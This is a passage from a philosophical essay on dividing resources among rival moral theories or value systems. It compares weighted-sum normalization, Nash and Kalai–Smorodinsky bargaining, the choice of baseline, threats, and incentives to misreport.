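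He argues that no method can escape the dilemma without comparing the theories. Without a comparison, after reading the paper she can say only that the two theories disagree about two options and that one theory is slightly more credible. She seems to have no alternative but to follow the more credible one. If options she can no longer reach make no difference, this commits her to the bold option in both situations.

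She can avoid this problem by fixing the exchange rate between the theories. If she always maximizes the credence-weighted sum at that rate, no available plan can be better than hers on every theory, because such a plan would have a higher sum. This is true even if the rate is arbitrary. Broad normalization with a fixed measure therefore passes Gustafsson's test, despite his objections to where the measure comes from.

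This guarantee depends on the weights being credences. Suppose instead that an election will give one of two parties 75% of the weight, and each is equally likely to win. The arbiter will then choose between an option that the winner rates at 5 and the loser at 1, and another that the winner rates at 2 and the loser at 6. On a fixed common scale, the first option scores 4 and the second scores 3, so the arbiter chooses the first. But before the election, each party expects 3 from the first option and 4 from the second, so both would prefer the arbiter to always choose the second.

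The figures come from an example of Gustafsson's in which the weights are credences. The problem doesn't arise there because evidence is more likely to favor a theory if the theory is true. Winning an election doesn't indicate that a party is right, so an arbiter whose weights come from votes or bargaining power has to fix both the weights and the scale in advance.

### When the weights depend on the option

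While narrow normalization lets the situation change the scale, Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, propose letting the situation change the weight each theory gets. They argue that people usually report their moral views about simplified scenarios, and that some theories are less reliable in practice. For example, a theory that depends on predicting consequences should count for less when there is no time to predict them well.

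In one example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can reach only one of two rooms. The room on the left contains scarce insulin that could save many diabetics, and the room on the right contains an unconscious patient. Act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, has 60% of the credence. Two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where they exist and calculates consequences only where they don't, has the other 40%.

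The robot has very little computing power, so its calculations are unreliable. Two-level utilitarianism has a rule about saving lives that covers the patient, but no rule that covers the insulin. The theory's rating is therefore reliable only for the right-hand room, where the adjustment raises the theory's credence from 40% to 87%.

| Theory | Rating, left | Credence, left | Rating, right | Credence, right |
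|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 60% | 0 | 13% |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 40% | 3 | 87% |
| Weighted total | **2.2** | | **2.61** | |

The robot goes right, although both theories prefer left. This violates the weak Pareto principle, because the overall ranking goes against a unanimous preference. Szabo and Modgil prove that such violations can occur under a class of rules that includes maximizing the credence-weighted sum.

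The proof assumes that each option can have its own set of credences, that the context can change those credences to any others that give every theory some weight, and that one theory's rating of one option is comparable with another theory's rating of a different option. The example needs the first assumption. If both rooms have the original credences, the right-hand room scores only 1.2 and the robot goes left, because a weighted sum can't overturn a unanimous preference when every option has the same weights.

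The third assumption requires a common zero as well as a common unit. If we add 5 to both of act utilitarianism's ratings, its preferences stay the same, but the totals become 5.2 for left and about 3.26 for right, so the robot goes left.

Szabo and Modgil don't regard the violation as a defect. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within groups reverses when the groups are combined. Their example is the University of California, Berkeley, which once admitted a higher proportion of men than women overall, although women had the higher admission rate in four of the six largest departments. This happened mainly because women were more likely to apply to departments that were hard to get into.

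The analogy explains how the reversal happens, but it doesn't give the robot a reason to go right. If its predictions are unreliable, the robot should be less sure how good it would be to save the insulin. That doesn't obviously make the patient's room the better choice when both theories still favor the insulin after allowing for the uncertainty. An arbiter who adjusted weights this way could also choose a division that every party considered worse than an available alternative.

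## Dividing without a common scale by bargaining rules

A weighted sum needs a common unit because it adds one system's gains to another's. If the arbiter multiplies the gains instead, the units no longer matter. The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule of this kind in 1950 for two people striking a bargain, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply a weighted version of it to moral theories. The arbiter first needs a baseline, the outcome from which gains count. She sets aside any option that leaves a system below its baseline, and from the rest she chooses the option x with the highest value of

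(u₁(x) − u₁(baseline))^w₁ × (u₂(x) − u₂(baseline))^w₂ × …

Measuring the first system's utilities in a unit one tenth the size makes all of its gains ten times as large. Every option's product then grows by the same factor, 10^w₁, so the ranking stays the same. Adding a constant to a system's utilities doesn't change the ranking either, because the constant cancels when the arbiter subtracts the baseline.

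In the example of the third galaxy, let each person's worst outcome be the baseline. Since the weights are equal, the arbiter can multiply the people's gains over that baseline. The products are 0 for bliss, 0.36 for the mixed society and 0 for freedom. If the freedom lover's utilities are multiplied by ten, the products become 0, 3.6 and 0. The mixed society wins both times, whereas the same rescaling gave the galaxy to freedom under the weighted sum.

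The mixed society would also win if both people rated it at 0.01, since any positive product beats zero. Bargaining theorists avoid this by counting gambles as options. A coin toss between bliss and freedom gives each person an expected gain of 0.5, for a product of 0.25, so the mixed society wins only if both people rate it above 0.5.

### Shares under the Nash rule

Linear systems, which the weighted sum can't persuade to share, do share under the Nash rule. If A's gain is its share x, B's gain is 1 − x and A's weight is w, the arbiter maximizes x^w·(1−x)^(1−w). It is easier to work with the logarithm of this product, which is highest at the same division:

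w·log x + (1 − w)·log(1 − x)

Moving resources to A raises the first term at a rate of w/x and lowers the second at a rate of (1−w)/(1−x). The two rates are equal when x = w, so each system's share equals its weight.

In the standard problem, B's gain is √(1−x). The logarithm of a square root is half the logarithm of the number, so B's term counts half as much as before, and A's share becomes 2w/(1+w). With equal weights, A gets 66.7% of the resources and B gets 33.3%.

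| A's weight | A's share, range normalization | A's share, Nash rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 2% |
| 33.3% | 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 75% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 99.7% | 94.7% |

Under the Nash rule, every system with some weight gets something, and A's share stays at 2% no matter what factor multiplies its utilities. When the arbiter used an anchored scale with a factor of 1,000, the same 1% weight gave A almost everything.

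These shares don't depend on the size of the stock. If B is soon satisfied, so that y of the 20 billion galaxies give it a utility of y/(1+y), the Nash rule gives it about 141,000 galaxies, exactly as many as range normalization does.

### Nash's axioms and a rival rule

Nash derived his rule from four conditions, which Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, find plausible for moral theories too:

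- Scale invariance: changing the unit or zero of anyone's utilities doesn't change the outcome.
- Pareto optimality: no available option dominates the outcome.
- Symmetry: if nothing about the attainable utilities distinguishes the parties, they end up with equal utility.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an option that the parties would not have chosen changes nothing.

Nash's rule is the only one that meets all four conditions. The weighted version drops symmetry so that the parties can have different weights. Adding utilities in fixed units violates scale invariance. Range normalization satisfies scale invariance but violates the last condition, which is why an unwanted monument could deprive B of almost its whole share.

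Scale invariance covers only changes of unit and zero. If B only ranks its shares, the arbiter could write B's utility as the share itself, and the Nash rule would give B half the stock, or as the square root of the share, and the rule would give B a third. So the rule doesn't help with theories that are only ordinal.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule in 1975, replacing the last of Nash's conditions with *monotonicity*, which requires that a party not end up worse off when new options let it gain more at every level of gain for the other. Their rule selects the best option at which both parties get the same fraction of the largest gain each could have had. Units cancel here too, because each fraction divides one party's gain by another gain of the same party.

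In the standard problem, the largest possible gain is 1 for each system, so the fractions are equal when x = √(1−x). A gets 61.8% of the resources and B gets 38.2%, which gives each 61.8% of its maximum utility. The Nash rule gives A 66.7% of its maximum and B 57.7%.

The two rules differ in how they treat options nobody would choose. Suppose B can no longer use more than half the stock, and the baseline is still nothing for either side. The Nash division doesn't change, because it is still available. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, B's largest possible gain falls to 0.71, and its share drops from 38.2% to 26.8%. Someone who agrees with Luce and Raiffa that a party's aspirations matter could accept this, even though B was never going to get more than half.

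With two linear systems of equal weight, both rules split the stock evenly. They also agree when the parties can compensate one another in something like money. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* notes that both rules then maximize the total surplus and divide it equally.

A more recent proposal for two parties, *Compromise by “multimatum”* (2026), builds a common scale from the bargaining situation. It scores a division for each party by the probability that the party would be worse off under a randomly chosen default. If A gets a share x of the stock and every division is equally likely to be the default, that probability is x for A and 1 − x for B. The scale therefore ignores B's diminishing returns, much as the Borda count does. It also depends on which defaults the arbiter includes.

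### Splitting the budget or tossing a coin

Under the Nash rule, James, the donor torn between reducing poverty and improving animal welfare, splits his budget in proportion to his credences if both theories are linear and he measures gains from each theory's worst outcome. People in his position often want such a split. But if his credences are 60% and 40%, a lottery with a 60% chance of giving the whole budget to poverty and a 40% chance of giving it all to animals scores equally well under the rule. This is because, under a linear theory, a 60% chance of the whole budget is worth exactly as much as 60% of it for certain.

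Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split a budget would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin for all of it. If they are right, the Nash rule recommends splitting without capturing why people want to split. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, is not sure he shares their intuition. One could also defend the lottery when thousands of donors each toss a coin, because their total giving would be close to a split, but this defense doesn't apply to an arbiter who divides the cosmos once.

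The rule treats the lottery as a compromise because it uses each theory's *expected* gain. In another example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, one option gives the first theory 2 and the second 1, while the other tosses a coin to decide which theory gets 2 and which gets 1. With equal credences, a weighted sum rates the options equally, but the Nash rule ranks the coin toss higher, since 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and 2 × 1 = 2. Yet one theory is certain to end up with only 1 under both options. This ranking may make sense for people, who can care about having a fair chance, but hardly for theories.

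This preference also violates independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Under independence, someone who is indifferent between two options should find a coin toss between them just as good as either one, but an arbiter using the Nash rule can prefer the toss. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count this as an objection in itself, since any real alternative to the weighted sum must violate at least one of the conditions of expected utility theory.

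### One decision or several

The Nash rule can also give different answers depending on whether the arbiter makes choices separately or together. For example, Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and also how to spend her budget. The lowest utility on each of her two theories is −10, and the table shows gains above that level.

| Combination | Gain, total utilitarianism | Gain, common-sense morality | Product |
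|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 19 | 19 | **361** |
| Kill one, help the homeless | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | 0 | 20 | 0 |

If Jenny makes one joint decision, she lets two die and reduces extinction risk. If she makes two separate decisions, the theories disagree about each, and under the Nash rule she tosses a fair coin each time. Each theory's expected gain is then 10 instead of 19.

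Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious problem. Nobody can treat all the choices in a lifetime as one decision, and there is no privileged way to split them into smaller decisions. A usable rule should therefore give much the same answer across many ways of splitting them.

The same thing happens when an arbiter hands out resources in installments. Suppose she divides the first half of the stock in the standard problem by the Nash rule, then divides the second half by the same rule, using what each side already has as the new baseline. A ends up with 60.7% of the total instead of 66.7%. As the installments get smaller, the division approaches 50:50, because B's utility is almost linear over a tiny amount. With k fixed at 1, the weighted sum gives A 75% whether the arbiter divides the stock in one step or many.

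### What scale invariance costs

When Jenny decides all the questions together, the bargaining rule follows each theory on the question that matters most by that theory's own standards. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this sensitivity to relative stakes within a theory. This sensitivity requires more than two options, but it doesn't require a common unit across theories.

In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves describes someone with 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable to abstaining, and 10% credence that it is seriously wrong. If she maximized expected choice-worthiness, she would probably abstain. Under the Nash rule, she eats meat with a probability of 90%. If the wrong became a thousand times worse, the gains to the theory that condemns eating meat would be a thousand times larger. The product that the Nash rule maximizes would then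 grow by the same factor for every option, so the probability would still be 90%.

Under the Nash bargaining rule, the result doesn't change if one value system has more at stake overall than another. If an arbiter gives equal weight to the humans-only and all-sentient views and can save either ten humans or 80 animals, she should toss a coin under this rule. The same would be true for any number of animals, because the rule discards the common unit that these two views share.

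Ignoring overall stakes also helps the rule resist fanaticism. If a theory that forbids lying has a credence of one in a million, it gets a one-in-a-million chance of determining whether to lie, however bad lying is on that theory. But this protection fails for some baselines. Suppose the first of two options is better by 1 unit on a theory with 99% of the credence, and the second is better on a theory with 1%. If the baseline is more than 99 units worse than the second option on the 99% theory, and no worse than the first option on the 1% theory, the Nash rule selects the second option. The 99% theory is in a weak bargaining position because failing to reach an agreement would be so bad on that theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it is unclear whether realistic cases of fanaticism meet this condition.

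Completely indifferent theories cause a different problem, which Greaves mentions at the end of her slides. A theory that values all options equally gains nothing from any of them, so if it has any credence, every product is zero and the rule gives almost no guidance. Such a theory has no effect in a weighted sum, but an arbiter using the Nash rule would have to leave it out.

### The verdict and a reply based on ownership

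In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that the Nash rule is worse than at least one version of the weighted sum. They object mainly that it approves lotteries and gives different verdicts on choices made separately and jointly, and they think the best case for it rests on the problem of fanaticism. The abstract of the published article calls it an open question which approach is better. The objection about separate choices does little to favor a weighted sum that the arbiter normalizes afresh for each choice, because that sum is open to the same objection.

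Kaczmarek and colleagues give the most developed reply. They argue that moral uncertainty calls for the best compromise between theories, rather than the best gamble, which is what uncertainty about facts calls for. In their starting point for bargaining, each theory owns a fraction of the decision-maker's resources equal to her credence in it. The theories can then make any deal that benefits them all.

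In one of their examples, Jane gives equal credence to total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, which holds that bringing people into existence is bad. She can fund a fertility program, a contraception program or malaria nets. Spending her whole fortune on fertility scores 10 under utilitarianism and −10 under anti-natalism. Contraception scores −10 and 10, and nets score 3 under both. If half the money goes to each theory's top-ranked program, the two programs cancel out and the result scores 0 under both theories. Starting from there, the Nash rule puts everything into nets, where the product of the two gains is 3 × 3 = 9.

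If the anti-natalist theory's utilities were ten times as large, nets would still win under the bargaining rule, but adding up the theories' utilities would favor contraception by 90 to 33.

Plant (2022) had already explored giving theories resources in proportion to credence in *Wheeling and dealing*, and Lloyd arrived at a similar idea independently. In Lloyd's main example, a donor has 60% credence in a theory that favors global health and 40% in one that favors future generations. Neither theory can offer anything that the other values more than its own cause, so no trade takes place and the donor divides her money 60:40.

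Lloyd objects that the Nash rule makes a theory's share depend on its attitude to risk, and sees no reason why it should. Suppose the health theory's utility is the square root of its share and the other theory's utility is linear. If the baseline is a lottery for all the money, in which each theory's chance of winning equals its credence, the health theory gets only about half, because it will accept less to avoid the risk of getting nothing. If the baseline is that neither theory gets anything, it gets 43%.

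Under his proposal, A and B in the standard problem would each own half the stock and keep it. The arbiter doesn't need to know their utility functions, let alone compare them. Utilities matter only when the systems want different things. For example, an easygoing majority could trade distant galaxies it owned for nearby ones.

Trade can also connect different decisions. Lloyd imagines Kathleen choosing a career and where to donate. One of her theories mainly favors climate research as her work, while the other mainly favors donations to global health. Lloyd's approach lets the health theory sell some of its share of her working hours to the climate theory for money. He argues that this approach avoids the problem of separate and joint choices because such contracts can cover her whole life. But Kathleen would then have to work out what her theories would agree to across a lifetime of decisions,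 which is close to the enormous joint decision that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider impractical.

A skeptic could also say that the proposal assumes its main result, because each system starts out owning a share equal to its weight and keeps that share when there is nothing to trade. People may have a prior claim to equal portions of a common stock, but it is less obvious why a theory with 30% of someone's credence should own 30% of her money.

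### Do people prefer the product or the sum?

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested which rule better matches people's judgments. They asked US adults to imagine a health department considering three proposals that affected three equal-sized groups. Depending on the scenario, the proposals shortened waits for appointments, shortened journeys, lengthened lives or lowered the cost of a medical visit. Participants picked the "best compromise".

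In one scenario, the first proposal saves the three groups $51, $1 and $1 per visit, the second saves them $1, $101 and $101, and the third saves each of them $51. The second proposal has the largest sum (203, against 153 for the third), but the third has the largest product (132,651, against 10,201 for the second).

The researchers chose 18 patterns of numbers on which the two rules disagreed and presented each in four contexts. Some participants also saw charts, which came in two kinds. In one, the proposal with the largest sum covered the greatest area, and in the other, the proposal with the largest product filled the greatest volume. Each version of the study produced 216 answers to these scenarios.

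| Charts shown | Chose the largest product | Chose the largest sum |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) |
| Volume | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) |
| Both | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) |
| None | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) |

The product won every time, and its margin over the sum was widest when participants saw only the chart designed to favor the sum. The result without charts is less reliable, because only 42% of participants without charts chose the best proposal in scenarios where the same proposal was best under both rules. Participants also preferred the product to maximizing the smallest gain, and to a sum with a penalty for inequality, whatever the size of the penalty, when the product and the penalized sum favored different proposals.

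Moore and colleagues also checked how often the choice of rule matters in existing collections of moral judgments. In the largest collection, the rules gave different results in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, or about 1.5%. The paper reports 15%, which doesn't match its counts.

The study supports the Nash rule as a description of what people consider a good compromise. It doesn't test whether they accept scale invariance, because within each scenario all the groups' gains were in the same unit, such as dollars or days. Participants could see that one group stood to gain 50 times as much as another. An arbiter between rival value systems often can't make that comparison, and it's unclear whether the participants would want her to ignore it if she could make it.

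Which proposal had the largest product also depended on counting gains from zero. If every group's savings in the dollar example were $50 higher under all three proposals, the second proposal would have the largest product as well as the largest sum.

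## Choosing the baseline

An arbiter who uses the Nash rule doesn't need a common unit, but she does need a baseline, and the baseline can determine the division as completely as a unit can. Moving the baseline doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks a fixed set of options, but it can change how the Nash rule ranks them, because that rule multiplies gains and the ratio between two gains depends on the baseline. An option that scores 14 offers twice the gain of one that scores 12 if the baseline is 10, but only a sixth more if the baseline is 0.

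Percentages of the best attainable outcome also depend on the baseline. *Stratified Utopia* credits exotic values with 99%, but this figure is correct only if they would otherwise have had nothing. If they would have held 90% of the cosmos anyway, they have gained nine of the remaining ten percentage points, or 90% of the possible gain.

### Dividing what is left above the baseline

Suppose two systems have linear utilities, and without an agreement A would hold a fraction a of the stock and B a fraction b. That leaves 1 − a − b to divide, and the two systems' gains must add up to this amount. When both systems started from nothing, the Nash rule divided the stock in proportion to their weights. It now divides the remainder the same way, so if A's weight is w, A's share is

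a + w·(1 − a − b)

If one side would hold 40% of the stock anyway and its rival would hold nothing, equal weights give each side half of the remaining 60%, so the first side ends up with 70%. The rival would need five sixths of the weight to end up with half the stock. If the two baseline shares add up to the whole stock, nothing remains to divide and the weights have no effect.

The standard problem shows the same pattern, although it isn't linear for B. The table gives the division under the Nash rule with equal weights.

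| Baseline | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither system gets anything | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| A holds 40%, B holds nothing | 80% | 20% |
| B holds 40%, A holds nothing | 31.9% | 68.1% |
| Each holds half | 50% | 50% |
| A coin toss for the whole stock | 63.1% | 36.9% |
| A fight for the whole stock that A has an 80% chance of winning | 88.9% | 11.1% |

A coin toss for the whole stock gives each system half on average, but B does worse with that baseline than with one in which it already holds half, because it will accept less than half to avoid the gamble.

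### A conflict with nothing to gain

The baseline matters most when whatever helps one side hurts the other. Suppose A wants to use as much of the cosmos as possible, and S wants A to use as little as possible, perhaps because S values untouched nature. If A uses a fraction x of the cosmos, A's utility is x and S's is −x, and the two utilities have equal weights.

| Baseline | A's gain | S's gain | Fraction A uses |
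|---|---|---|---|
| An empty cosmos | x | −x | 0% |
| A uses everything | x − 1 | 1 − x | 100% |
| Each side's worst outcome | x | 1 − x | 50% |

If the baseline is an empty cosmos, any use by A leaves S worse off than the baseline, so the arbiter has to rule it out. If the baseline is A using everything, any restriction leaves A worse off. Whatever level of use the arbiter chose as the baseline, she would end up with that same level as the outcome, since no change could benefit both sides.

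Setting the baseline at each side's worst outcome avoids this because the two outcomes can't both happen. A's worst is an empty cosmos and S's worst is a full one. Each side therefore has something to gain, and with unequal weights A would use a fraction of the cosmos equal to its weight.

### What speaks for each candidate

When people bargain, the baseline may be a matter of fact, namely what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that bargaining between moral theories is only a metaphor, and that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories disagreed. They suggest choosing whatever baseline gives satisfactory results. Their candidates include each theory's worst outcome, doing nothing, and a lottery in which each theory's chance of dictating the choice equals the decision-maker's credence in it.

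A baseline of doing nothing is easy to describe and doesn't reward strength. But it fully satisfies S, and it isn't neutral when inaction is one of the options. If Jenny does nothing, two people die but she kills nobody, and common-sense morality recommends this option.

If the baseline is the status quo, nobody has to accept less than they already hold. But this baseline favors whoever claimed resources first, and it gives no guidance about galaxies that nobody holds. People may also disagree about what the status quo is. In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, Armstrong gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis. The Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets took it to be that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States did in Turkey. Likewise, a union may treat decent pay as the default, while management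 treats a profitable company as the default.

Armstrong thinks settling on some default matters more than finding exactly the right one, because people can adjust their expectations once they know the default. That is plausible for parties who will deal with each other many times. It is less reassuring when a single division is permanent, since the table for the standard problem shows how much a party can lose from an unfavorable default.

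A lottery over dictators guarantees each system at least the expected utility of getting its favorite outcome with a probability equal to its weight. In the linear case, this already determines the division, and each system's share equals its weight. But the lottery is not well defined if a system has several favorite outcomes and other systems prefer some of these to others. Suppose A and B have equal weights, and B wants one galaxy and doesn't care what happens to the other 20 billion. A's expected share is about half if B as dictator would leave those galaxies empty, but nearly everything if B would give them to A.

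The expected outcome of conflict is a realistic baseline when the parties could fight. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) argues that agents with different values may all expect to do better by compromising than by continuing to fight for a winner-takes-all result. An agreement that gives a party less than it expects from fighting is unlikely to last. *A Theory of Agreements in the Shadow of Conflict* derives the whole agreement from how conflict would be resolved. If the disagreement outcome is specified for every possible set of options, a weak condition of individual rationality is enough to determine a unique agreement.

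A conflict baseline turns military strength into a claim on resources, which gives the parties a reason to arm. It also counts bargaining power twice if the arbiter has already based the weights on that power.

### How a rejected option can set the baseline

When the options are limited, each side's worst outcome can always serve as the baseline, and using it gives neither A nor S a veto. But this baseline depends on which options are listed. Abdullah's four grant applications are an example of this, assuming he has equal credence in the all-sentient and humans-only views and applies the Nash rule.

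| Baseline | All-sentient view | Humans-only view | Product for cash transfers | Product for disease eradication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of all four applications | −50 | 0 | **600** | 585 |
| Worst undominated application | 10 | 0 | 0 | **45** |

If the rejected rat research counts when setting the baseline, the all-sentient view gains 60 from cash and 65 from eradicating the disease. Those gains are so similar that the humans-only view's slight preference for cash makes cash win. If Abdullah sets the baseline using only undominated options, cash is the all-sentient view's worst outcome, so it offers that view no gain and the disease project wins.

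Nash's independence condition doesn't prevent this reversal, because it applies only when the baseline stays fixed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take the case as a reason to measure from the worst undominated option. The rat research doesn't affect the lottery over dictators either, because neither view would choose it. With this lottery as the baseline, the disease project is the only single application that leaves neither view worse off, though the Nash rule would do slightly better by funding it with 78% probability and the vegan leaflets otherwise.

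Leaving out dominated options doesn't always help. In the standard problem, if A slightly prefers the monument to having the whole stock and B rates the monument at −9, the monument is undominated and becomes B's baseline. B's share under the Nash rule then falls from 33.3% to 0.3%, almost exactly as it did under range normalization.

### Threats as baselines

Armstrong worries in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that measuring gains from the worst outcome invites extortion. A party that can create an outcome its rival dreads improves its position without carrying out the threat. Suppose S could wreck something A already has, leaving A at −0.5 instead of 0. Measured from each side's worst outcome, A's gain is now x + 0.5 and S's is still 1 − x, so the fraction A may use falls from 50% to 25%. If S could push A down to −1, A would get nothing.

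Measuring only from undominated options would block this threat. If S gets no benefit from the wreckage, an empty cosmos is just as good for S and better for A. But it wouldn't block outcomes that a party would enjoy bringing about, such as A building the monument.

The linear formula shows how strong the incentive is. With equal weights, A gains half a percentage point for every point it adds to its own baseline or takes off B's. If A has more than half the weight, it gains more from each point it takes off B's baseline than from each point it adds to its own.

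Armstrong defines extortion by comparison with a default. The extorter threatens to do something that would leave the victim below the default, would also harm the extorter, and makes sense only as a way to force the victim to give in. Threatening not to trade is not extortion if the default is that everyone keeps their own goods, because refusing only returns both sides to that default. This test can be hard to apply. If one person has all the food and another has all the water, both die without trade, and it is unclear whether an outcome neither would ever accept can be the default.

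Nash proposed in 1953 that the parties' threats should set the baseline. Each party chooses what it would do if talks failed, knowing that the two choices together will be the baseline. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* gives an example in which two players get 3 each if both act selfishly and 4 each if both cooperate. The second player also has an option that reduces its own utility to 2 and the first player's to −3.

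| Baseline | First player's baseline | Second player's baseline | First player's result | Second player's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both act selfishly | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| The threat | −3 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.75 |

If the threat is the baseline, the first player ends up with less than they would have without bargaining. The paper objects that this baseline requires a party to commit to carrying out a threat that would also hurt that party, and that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion. If so, an arbiter shouldn't measure one party's gains from what the other threatens to do.

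What each party would get by acting alone doesn't always work as a baseline. In another of the paper's examples, three players who act separately get 5, 5 and 15. A compromise could raise these figures to 6, 6 and 17. But the first two players could instead work together on a goal they share and get 8 each, leaving the third with 5. They therefore have no reason to accept the compromise, and no possible outcome gives them 8 each while the third player keeps 15. The paper suggests setting each player's baseline at the best it could achieve if the others formed the coalitions that were worst for it, provided those coalitions pursued their own members' interests efficiently instead of making threats.

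Threats can be wasteful even if nobody carries them out. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (2002), model parties who can divert resources into "guns", which improve their position if talks fail but leave less to divide. When the parties are alike, they all do best under the equal sacrifice rule, where the threat matters least. Under this rule, each party gives up the same amount of utility compared with the best it could hope for. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource in the Context of the Classical Liberal Argument for Peace* uses a related model and finds that the Nash rule always leads to some arming, while other rules can support peace without weapons if the gains from trade are large enough.

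These results come from theoretical models, but they give an arbiter a practical reason to keep military strength out of the baseline when the parties still have time to arm. She can't just adopt the equal sacrifice rule, because comparing sacrifices requires the common unit she lacks. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor looks instead for "kinder fallback points" that depend less on threats, and treats the problem as open.

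### The mutual worth bargaining solution

A baseline can also affect a weighted sum if the arbiter uses it to set the units. In *Gains from trade* (2013), Armstrong proposes such a rule, the *mutual worth bargaining solution*. It sets each party's utility to 0 at the default and 1 at the outcome that party would get if it also controlled all of the other party's decisions. The arbiter then maximizes the sum.

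The rule is meant to reflect differences in power. Armstrong imagines a galactic republic negotiating with a slug that owns at most one leaf. Controlling the slug would gain the republic only a leaf, so the scaling multiplies the republic's utilities by an enormous factor to make that gain equal 1. The slug could gain a galaxy, so the scaling shrinks its utilities just as drastically. The republic therefore gets almost everything. A high-stakes view with few resources would likewise get little, because it has so much to gain.

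Unlike the Nash rule, this one can leave a party below its baseline. Suppose A and B in the standard problem each own half the stock. Gaining B's half would raise A's utility by 0.5, while gaining A's half would raise B's by only 0.29, because B's returns diminish. The scaling therefore favors B, which ends up with 72.9% of the stock, and A loses almost half of what it owned. If the baseline gave each party nothing, A would get 75%, as under range normalization.

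Armstrong expects such losses to be rare and thinks they are worth risking. He argues that a party that might lose 1/4 in one negotiation might gain 1/2 in the mirror-image negotiation with someone else, so it should expect to benefit if it has no idea whom it will meet. But the unit depends on the partner, and a quarter of what it would be worth to control a strong partner may be far more than half of what it would be worth to control a weak one. One commenter compared the argument to the two-envelopes problem for a similar reason. A party also usually knows something about its own position. For example, a party with a linear view can predict that it will often lose to parties whose views have diminishing returns.

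Another commenter, Wei Dai, pointed out that when both sides have linear utilities, the richer side receives everything. Suppose Alice owns 51 units and Carol owns 49. Alice has slightly less to gain from controlling Carol's units than Carol has from controlling Alice's, so Alice's utilities get the larger factor and she receives all 100 units. A further comment showed that Alice should then refuse an offer of one more unit for her and five more for Carol. The offer makes both of them better off before the bargaining starts, but it also makes Carol richer than Alice, so Carol would take everything.

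*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* rejects the rule because it can leave a participant worse off, which is also why the paper rejects variance normalization. The paper adds that maximizing a sum is not a reason to prefer the rule, since the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes also maximize some weighted sum. Armstrong allows that the arbiter could consider only outcomes in which nobody falls below the default. In the standard problem, where A and B each start with half the stock, they would then keep what they have.

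## Exaggeration and concealment by the parties

An arbiter who divides resources between real parties has to ask them what they value, and they may not answer honestly. A person weighing moral theories avoids this problem by working out for herself what each theory implies, unless she appoints a delegate for each theory and rewards the delegates for getting their way.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

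In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, any voting rule that doesn't let a single voter decide will sometimes reward a voter for misreporting. Gibbard's version also covers ballots with grades or scores, so asking for utilities instead of rankings doesn't remove the problem. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong makes the corresponding point that a party can sometimes gain by lying unless the normalization makes one party a dictator or sometimes selects an option that everyone considers worse than another.

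These results rule out any guarantee that parties will be honest under every possible combination of preferences. They don't imply that lying always helps the liar, or that a liar will know which lie to tell. With only two options, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie.

The theorems also don't apply if the arbiter already knows enough about what the parties want. In the standard problem, she knows that each system wants as much of the stock as possible. She could give each system half the stock, whatever its delegates report. The delegates would then have no reason to lie, and nothing would be wasted.

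But if she uses no lotteries and leaves nothing unallocated, only a fixed division of this kind gives the parties no reason to lie. If a party's share depended on its own report, its delegate would send whichever report produced the largest share. So neither party's share can depend on its own report, and since A gets whatever B doesn't, neither report can affect the division at all. An arbiter who wants to take account of B's diminishing returns has to accept some risk of lying.

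Lotteries provide another exception. In *Strategy-Proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, Bhaskar, Peters and Sen give a new proof of Aanund Hylland's theorem about rules that turn reported utilities into lotteries. If no one can gain by lying under such a rule, and the rule respects unanimous agreement in a weak sense, it must be a *random dictatorship*, a lottery over dictators like the one considered as a baseline. In the standard problem, this amounts to a coin toss for the whole stock. An even split is just as good for A and raises B's expected utility from 0.5 to 0.71.

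Repeated lotteries are also dangerous. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* describes a theory with 0.1% of the credence that favors pressing a "doomsday button", such as one that shuts down the internet forever. A single draw will probably not select that theory, but the chance that the button has been pressed rises to 63% after 1,000 draws.

### How lying pays under each method

Suppose each value system in the standard problem has a delegate, and only one delegate lies. The table shows the liar's share before and after the lie, with equal weights.

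| Method | False claim | Honest share | Share after lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No normalization, k = 1 | A's stakes are twice as high | 75% | 93.75% |
| Range | B has no use for less than 99% of the stock | 25% | 99% |
| Variance | The same | 37.5% | 99% |
| Nash rule | B's returns don't diminish | 33.3% | 50% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky rule | The same | 38.2% | 50% |

Without normalization, the delegates can exaggerate by multiplying the utilities they report. B's delegate could respond to A's exaggeration with a larger one, and neither has any reason to stop.

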